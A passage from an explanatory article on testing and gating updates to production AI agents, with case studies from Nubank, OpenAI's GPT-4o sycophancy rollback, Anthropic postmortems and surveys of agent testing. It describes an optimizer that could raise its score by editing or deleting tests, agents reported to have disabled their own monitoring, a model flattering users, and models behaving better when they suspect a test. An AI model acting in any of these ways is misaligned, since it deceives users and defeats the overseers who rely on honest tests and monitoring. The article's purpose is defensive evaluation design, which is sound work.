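Here *d̄* is the average gain according to the usual grader on *n* tasks, and *w̄* is the average amount by which that grader overstates the gain on *m* calibration tasks. The square-root terms allow for chance, and *e* and *c* are the parts of the error budget assigned to the two samples.

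Suppose the shop's judge scores the agent's first candidate 0.25 above the baseline on 5,000 tasks. Staff check another 5,000 and find that the judge overstates the gain by 0.05. With one main objective, two protected abilities and a 5% total budget, *e* and *c* are each about 0.5%, and the allowances for chance are 0.046 and 0.092. *L* is therefore 0.25 − 0.046 − 0.05 − 0.092, or about 0.06. The candidate narrowly meets a required gain of 0.05, although the best estimate of its real gain is 0.20.

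A change moves through four states. It starts as a *candidate*, frozen so that nobody can alter it, and becomes *audit-passed* if it meets every requirement. It then enters a *canary*, with limited traffic or permissions, and becomes *committed* if the canary succeeds. If the evidence is inconclusive, the team keeps the current version and records the result separately from a rejection. Because the candidate is frozen, any shared notes that an agent with memory writes during the canary must go into the queue for a later candidate.

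### The simulations and their price

Lonkar tested the method only in simulation. Correcting for an optimistic grader blocked every harmful change, but also some helpful ones. With 5,000 observations per sample, the corrected gate accepted 52.6% of helpful changes when the grader was unbiased, 76.2% when it was mildly optimistic and 65.7% when it was very optimistic. These rates should have been nearly equal because the method subtracts the bias, so the exact figures are not very reliable. With 20,000 or more observations per sample, the gate accepted every helpful change.

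Another simulation shows how the correction can fail. Every change made the agent worse by 0.10, but the grader overrated the changes by 0.25, so they looked like gains of 0.15. The calibration sample came from easier conditions and showed a bias of only 0.05. After the correction, the harmful changes still looked like gains of 0.10, and the gate accepted at least one of them in each of the 3,000 series, even with 100,000 observations per sample. The shop could make this mistake by calibrating its judge on short replies and then testing a candidate that writes long apologies.

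The method is also very expensive because it needs so many observations. Under Lonkar's planning formula, reliably accepting a first candidate whose true gain exceeds the requirement by 0.10 takes 84,564 observations for each measure. The hundredth candidate needs 231,929 because its share of the error budget is smaller. Of the 84,564 observations for the first candidate, 67,651 are for calibration. If staff spent three minutes on each of these, the work would take about 3,380 hours and cost about $135,000 at $40 an hour.

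Most of this cost comes from the unreliable grader. If code can check the result exactly, as with a refund amount, the shop needs no calibration sample, and the same formula requires about 4,200 pairs of runs, which cost about $850 at 10 cents a run. The formula is deliberately cautious, and Lonkar suggests that less conservative statistics could reduce the number. Only people can provide a trusted verdict on tone, so for changes to tone the shop would do better to let a developer propose a few a year than to let an optimizer try hundreds.

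### Whether an update fits the system around it

A change can improve the average score and still break something nearby. In their work on simulated robot arms, Qin and colleagues check each new version of a skill for four kinds of compatibility. The robot is an *embodied agent*, meaning one that acts through a physical or simulated body, but the checks also suit the refund agent:

| Compatibility | Problem it might reveal in the shop | What happens to the update |
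|---|---|---|
| Interface | A new skill calls a tool that the agent doesn't have | Rejection |
| Policy | A new skill issues store credit, for which the shop has set no limit | Rejection or human review |
| Behavioural | The agent retries failed payments far more often | Only isolated tests or shadow runs |
| Recovery | The agent saves notes that the previous release can't read | Use only with close monitoring and a rollback ready |

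The behavioural check compares success, speed, retries, policy violations, anomalies and recovery between the old and new versions. An update can fail this check even if it raises the success rate. The results are not combined into one score, so that a good result on one check can't make up for a bad one on another.

Qin and colleagues ran six rounds of upgrades, repeated with 15 random seeds. When each new version immediately replaced the old one, the arm completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With the checks and staged release, no activation was unsafe in any round, but the arm completed 67.4% of its tasks, a drop of 5.5 percentage points. If each seed counts as one observation, zero unsafe activations in the last round is still compatible with a true rate of up to 18%. Rollback worked in 79.8% of the cases where an active version began to drift,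 so a team can't rely on it to recover from every bad update.

These checks catch some harms that a comparison of average scores would miss, such as notes that the old release can't read. They don't show whether a small gain was luck, so an agent that frequently updates itself also needs an error budget.

### Keeping the agent away from its gates

An optimizer keeps any change that raises the score. If it can edit the discounted-scarf test, it can raise the score by changing the expected refund from $30 to $40, or by deleting the test, as surely as by correcting the prompt. This requires write access to the test but no intention to cheat. Tests and monitoring therefore both need protection from changes by the software they check. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI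 agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The shop should therefore enforce the separation with permissions rather than instructions to the agent. The optimizer's account can propose edits to the prompt, skills and tool descriptions. A different account runs the tests, and only that account can read the audit tasks. The optimizer can't write to the graders, the gate's thresholds, the monitoring settings or the stop flag. Lonkar also wants a controller that is independent of the candidate. It would number each candidate, so that the agent can't restart the count, and would stop the canary if necessary.

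A candidate can still influence its grader through its replies. If an LLM judge gives higher scores to confident language, an optimizer will probably make the agent sound more confident. Lonkar recommends grading with code, or with people who don't know which version they are grading, and warns against relying only on a learned classifier where a violation is unacceptable. Starting each test run from a clean state also matters, because an agent with the scarf in its memory could give the right answer without having learned the rule.

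### Microsoft's loop with human approval

Microsoft's post *Improve production agents with closed-loop evaluations in Microsoft Foundry* (6 November 2026) describes how a commercial product divides this work. An alert or a schedule starts each cycle. The team first rules out causes that a new prompt can't fix, such as a tool outage, a different mix of requests or a change to the grader. It then samples production traces, and people review the correct outcome for each.

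The post's example is also a refund agent. A refund request times out, and the agent sends it again without checking whether the first one succeeded. The optimizer proposes up to four candidates, which might change the refund skill so that the agent checks the status first. It uses one set of tasks to write the changes and another to rank them. It can't access the third set, which is used for the release decision, or edit the files that contain the release criteria. All requests from one incident must go into the same set, so that near copies of a training task don't appear in the final test.

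After someone selects a candidate, the pipeline opens a request for an engineer to review the changes. It then tests both versions on the third set and blocks the candidate if any evaluation record is missing. A candidate that passes serves 5% of new sessions, then 25%. Microsoft describes a related feature in its account of Gulf Air, an airline that put two agents into service on 9 November. Microsoft says developers using that feature decide whether to promote a candidate, and nothing changes the active agent automatically. Gulf Air had done much of the work by hand, running test questions in batches of about 100 and having colleagues look for problems the tests missed. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026), the optimizer is still in preview.

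An engineer approving a new skill can see that it contradicts the refund policy, but can't tell from its wording whether a three-point gain was luck. The third set of tasks helps to check for luck in the first cycle. Later cycles reuse the same tasks to decide which version survives, and Microsoft advises adding fresh traces periodically to reduce overfitting. The post sets no limit on the total chance of error across cycles. If the shop ran this loop every month, it could draw entirely new release tasks each time and give each of the year's 12 tests a 0.4% chance of accepting a useless change. That would keep the chance of accepting any useless change during the year just under 5%.

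## How well the practices work and how many teams use them

Researchers have mostly measured these practices one at a time. In Chawla and Koul's experiment, for example, replay tests caught 62% of the code changes that altered an agent's behaviour on a recorded input. Few studies test whether the whole process produces better agents, which matters more to a company deciding whether to adopt it. One of the most detailed of these studies comes from Nubank, the digital bank that starts new versions of its support agent at 1–5% of traffic.

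### How Nubank calibrated its judges

Nubank's own staff wrote *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, which covers five agents. The main case is an agent for customers who ask where their new card is. It can look up the customer's details, check the delivery and order a replacement card.

The team first built LLM judges, each with one narrow question, such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data or whether its reply was concise. Three analysts who knew the bank's procedures labelled each example and explained their verdicts, and the majority verdict became the correct answer. An optimizer then improved the judges' instructions. It had GPT-5.1 read the analysts' explanations and the errors made by the judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, and propose new wording. The team kept 30% of the examples out of this process and used them to measure accuracy. These are the results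 for four of the five judges:

| What the judge checks | Labelled examples | Always giving the commoner verdict | Handwritten instructions | Optimised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to replace a card | 888 | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Verification of the customer's input | 90 | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Use of delivery data | 816 | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51% | 74% | 77% |

With handwritten instructions, the input-verification judge was less accurate than a rule that always gave the more common verdict. Optimised instructions raised its accuracy to 89%, but that is 24 correct verdicts on only 27 examples (30% of 90). The reported margin of error is zero because it reflects only the variation between five repeats. Wilson's formula, which accounts for the small sample, gives an interval of 72% to 96%.

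The team also gave seven models the same instructions for the first judge and measured how well they agreed. With the handwritten version, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had a kappa of 0, because the smaller model gave every example the same verdict. With the optimised version, their kappa was 0.745, and GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.950. These figures show that the instructions had become clearer, but not that the verdicts were correct, since models can agree and still be wrong. The kappa of 0 is also hard to reconcile with the 78% accuracy in the table, because a model that gave every example the same verdict would have been right only about half the time.

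### Judge scores and customers' reactions

Nubank tested its first version, V0, and ten later versions on real customers. Each new version started at 1% of traffic, and the team used the judges' scores to exclude versions that looked weak. V0 could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to a person. Later versions added a step-by-step procedure based on the one staff follow, tools to track deliveries and retrieve customer data, and the ability to replace a card without a person's help. Some also detected frustrated customers and transferred them early.

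The bank measured satisfaction with a transactional net promoter score, which is based on asking customers straight after a support conversation how likely they are to recommend the company. On the usual scale of 0 to 10, the score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6. The bank also measured the self-service rate, the share of customers who solve their problem without help from a person. Satisfaction rose by 37 points and self-service by 29. The gain in satisfaction could result from 18.5% of customers moving from the bottom group to the top one, so it doesn't mean that 37% more customers were satisfied.

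A team can raise its agent's satisfaction score by transferring every difficult case to staff, but this lowers the self-service rate. The card agent improved on both measures, so a shift towards easier cases can't fully explain the improvement.

Versions with better judge scores also tended to have larger gains in customer satisfaction. V8 and V10 had the largest gains, and their judged failure rates averaged about 20 to 25 points below V0's. V6 barely improved on either measure. Nubank concludes that pre-release scores reliably predict results after release.

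The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Judges and customers will both prefer an agent that can track a parcel and replace a card to one that can only search help pages, however its developers test it. The new tools could therefore produce much of the correlation even if the judges were poor at comparing two versions with the same tools, which is harder and is what a release gate usually has to do. Screening also removed some of the versions that would have tested the judges best. If the judges wrongly rejected a good version, customers had little or no chance to show that it was good.

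The A/B tests are good evidence that later versions served customers better than V0. They can't show how much the judges contributed, because no Nubank team built the same agent without judges. The bank could test this by giving two teams the same tools and deadline and letting only one use the judges. A cheaper test would be to give 1% of customers a few rejected versions that had failed on quality but not on safety, and see whether those versions did worse.

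A comparison of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 gives slightly better evidence, because the versions differed mainly in the model. GPT-5 at first answered without looking up the customer's data, whereas GPT-4.1 had inferred from context that it should. The team fixed this by adding one instruction to call the tools first. The judges then found lower failure rates for GPT-5 on everything except conciseness, and GPT-5 also did better with customers. The judges' ranking matched the customer results, but this could be chance, since a judge that guessed would rank a single pair correctly half the time.

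### Nubank's five agents

Nubank used the same process for four more agents. The table gives the changes in A/B tests and the remaining gap between each agent's satisfaction score and that of expert staff, all in percentage points:

| Agent | Gap to staff | Change in self-service | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card management | 1.1 below | Up 4.8 | Up 38.3 |
| Product explainer | 6.2 below | Down 1.5 | Up 12.3 |
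| Credit limit | 7.1 below | Up 7.5 | Up 4.5 |
| Card delivery | 10 below | Up 29 | Up 37 |
| Debt management | 23.6 below | Up 2.9 | Up 40 |

Satisfaction rose in all five cases. Nubank reports these results without sample sizes or confidence intervals, so smaller changes, such as the credit-limit agent's 4.5 points, could be partly due to chance. The comparison with staff probably favors the agents, because customers an agent can't help are passed to staff, who therefore handle more of the difficult cases.

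Nubank attributes the product explainer's lower self-service rate to temporary failures of requests to the language model. Retries or a fallback model might prevent these failures, but better prompts and judges wouldn't. The bank could use its traces to check this explanation. If it is right, the rate should not have fallen in sessions where every request succeeded.

Satisfaction gains that came with better judge scores varied widely between agents, so a team can't use one agent's results to estimate how much another agent's customers will benefit. The debt-management agent's satisfaction score rose by 40 points, although its failures fell by only 3.5 points. The credit-limit agent cut two kinds of failure by 15 and 11 points, but its satisfaction score rose by 4.5 points.

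### An update that users liked

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that good test scores and a good A/B result can both mislead. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to the model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well on most prepared tests, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

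The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also used such ratings, so it had the same bias, and a larger test would have had it too. Similarly, if a refund agent pleases customers by paying them too much, their ratings won't reveal the problem, however much traffic the test covers. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, and OpenAI suspects that they did harm together.

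The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also promised that problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, could block future releases even when A/B results look good.

Nubank's main measure, customer satisfaction, has a similar weakness. A debt adviser that told customers what they wanted to hear might score well and leave them deeper in debt. Judges that check the advice against the customer's financial data offer some protection, but only if they check for the kinds of mistakes that customers rate highly.

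### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes faults in the systems that run its models. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August and grew after a routine change in how the servers shared their load, reaching 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a bug in a compiler (the software that translates code into instructions for a chip), could make a model discard its most likely next word.

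Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canaries. The evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

Small faults of this kind are very hard to detect from an average. Suppose the wrong server raises an agent's failure rate from 10% to 60%. If that server handles 0.8% of runs, the overall success rate falls from 90% to 89.6%. Detecting this fall with 90% power takes about 98,000 runs of each version, by the formula that gave 215 runs for a fall to 80%.

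The first fault also affected users unevenly. Once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong kind of server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, and some had many. A company testing from a single account could have seen no problem or a severe one.

Anthropic investigated because users complained, and it deployed a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. The company then developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems.

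### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, seven months later, in April 2026. It is closer to the shop's situation because Claude Code is an agent, and Anthropic had changed the agent's settings, its prompt and the code that controls it.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse performance and much shorter waits for most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how large a drop in performance users would accept. Users complained that the agent had become less intelligent, and the company reversed the change after 34 days.

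On 26 March, Anthropic made a change intended to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The code should have deleted the agent's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had chosen its actions. The change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce internally. A test that resumed a session after a simulated hour and continued for several turns might have caught it. Anthropic fixed the bug after 15 days.

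On 16 April, Anthropic added a prompt instruction that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of tests had found no regression. While investigating users' complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. It now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

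When a company's own staff use a model, they sometimes find failures that its tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that appeared during limited internal use of a long-running model and that existing pre-release evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

None of these accounts shows how often release checks fail. Companies publicly explain releases that go wrong but seldom say how many bad versions their tests have blocked. Nubank's study probably has the opposite bias, because a company has little reason to publish a method that made no difference. To let others estimate how much release checks help, a company would have to publish every candidate it tested, including those it rejected, and any faults it found later.

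### When a model suspects a test

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, which could make the measured rate of violations far too low. Some models write during evaluations that they suspect they are being tested.

Suppose a model never breaks a rule when it suspects a test and breaks one in 5% of runs when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of 1,000 test runs, the team will see about five violations in the other 100, an overall rate of 0.5%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real sessions, it will break a rule in 4.5% of all real sessions, nine times the measured rate. Increasing the test to 10,000 runs would make the 0.5% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

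A model that says it suspects a test may still act as it would have anyway. It may also suspect a test without saying so, so counting such remarks may underestimate how often models suspect one. If a candidate version recognises tests more often than the baseline, it may seem safer in a comparison without being safer.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested probably matters little when the shop tests for ordinary mistakes. An agent that has lost the instruction about the amount paid will refund $40 either way. Suspicion matters more in tests with hostile instructions, such as the gift note with a demand for $500. The shop can base those tests on recorded sessions to make them look realistic, then compare the violation rate with the rate in a random sample of live sessions. The limit in the refund tool's code applies regardless of what the agent suspects.

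### How teams evaluate agents in use

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 86 people whose agents were in production or pilot trials. They collected the data between April and November 2025. In the survey, which allowed more than one answer, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rules.

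Only 31 people answered this question, so the 74% represents 23 people. In a random sample of that size, the 95% interval would be 57% to 86%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the researchers recruited people through events and their own professional networks.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set, which Pan and colleagues define as a selected set of tasks with expected results. These teams relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring, so many of them probably had no fixed set of tasks to run before a release. Some lacked public data and would have needed months to collect and label their own. One built voice agents with different tools and dialogue for each client, so a shared test set made little sense. Another team got feedback on its insurance agent only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

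Teams made up for weak tests by limiting what their agents could do. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some of the interviewed teams let an agent read production data but not change it, or had engineers carry out the actions it proposed. All the interviewed teams that used LLM judges also had people review some of the results. Two of these teams sent low-confidence cases to experts and checked a random sample of the others. Some teams kept old models running because newer ones broke their agents.

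These habits may have changed since 2025, when fewer companies sold tools for testing agents. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### Tests in open-source projects

More recently, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of 157 open-source agent projects as it stood in May 2026. Each project had at least 100 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow.

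| Kind of test in the project | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Tests of security or safety | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Tests for prompt injection and similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

The better tests cover the agent's actions as well as its code. One browser agent's tests check that it can't open forbidden sites and that passwords don't appear in the page contents it records. Evaluations for Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, check whether the model chooses the expected tools.

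Protections were more common than tests of them. In 45 projects, untrusted text, such as a web page or file, could influence a later action. Of these, 39 had some form of approval or authorisation for sensitive actions. But 97.8% of the projects that needed prompt-injection tests lacked them. Dai and colleagues recommend giving each important protection a test that fails when someone removes it. The shop could check that it has such a test for its refund limit by switching off the limit in a copy of the refund tool and confirming that a test fails.

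The study records whether projects have tests, but not whether the tests work or whether anyone runs them. A project with one security test counts the same as one with a thousand. Coding and browser agents are overrepresented, and companies' private agents may be tested much more or less thoroughly than the agents studied. The researchers settled difficult classifications by discussion and didn't measure how often they had agreed beforehand.

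In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) counted individual tests instead of projects and found that prompts appear in only about 1% of them. The shop's original fault came from deleting a sentence from a prompt, so very few tests of the usual kind could catch it.

*Tangent* (Rangeet Pan, Stennett and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects concern security, performance, resilience and similar properties. Huo and colleagues, summarizing the study, add that most of these tests are about security, with much less attention to performance, memory and resilience. Their summary gives the percentages but not the number of projects, and it isn't independent confirmation because Rangeet Pan worked on both papers.

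Security and safety tests can make up only 7–8% of all tests even though 60.5% of projects have some. A project with 15 security tests out of 200 counts fully towards the share of projects, but only 7.5% of its tests concern security. The low share of tests isn't necessarily a fault, because ordinary code needs many small tests, while a few good attack scenarios may be enough for security. Only eight projects have prompt-injection tests, which is a clearer sign of a gap.

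### What evidence from ordinary software can show

There is much more evidence for continuous delivery in ordinary software, but it is also observational. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now at Google, has surveyed software professionals for over a decade. The surveys cover how often teams release, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of releases cause a failure and how quickly the team recovers. The book *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) is based on about 23,000 survey responses from this research. Teams that reported using practices such as automated testing and frequent merging also tended to report faster releases and fewer failures.

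DORA's respondents reported both their practices and their results, and DORA didn't assign these practices at random. Skilled engineers with a well-designed system may find it easier both to automate tests and to release safely, which would produce the same pattern even if the tests did little.

Some of the benefits should carry over. An agent's tools and controlling code are ordinary software, and a quick, rehearsed rollback is useful for any product. But the share of releases that cause a failure includes only failures that somebody notices. Ordinary software often fails visibly, with a crash or an error message. A shop whose agent overpaid refunds to thousands of customers could still report no failed releases if it never compared the refunds with what customers had paid. Its recovery time would also look short if it counted only the minutes needed to restore the old prompt and not the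 time spent correcting payments.

Releasing in small steps makes it easier to find the cause of a fault. The GPT-4o update combined several changes, which made this harder. But with agents, small steps can also make a gradual decline harder to detect, which is not a problem in most ordinary software. If an agent's success rate falls from 90% to 80% over ten releases, one point at a time, detecting the first fall takes about 16,100 runs of each version, compared with 215 for a single ten-point fall. Comparing new releases with an older anchor release therefore matters most to teams that release often.

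DORA's measures are also based on a team's own releases, but an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025 could have got worse even if its company released nothing that month.
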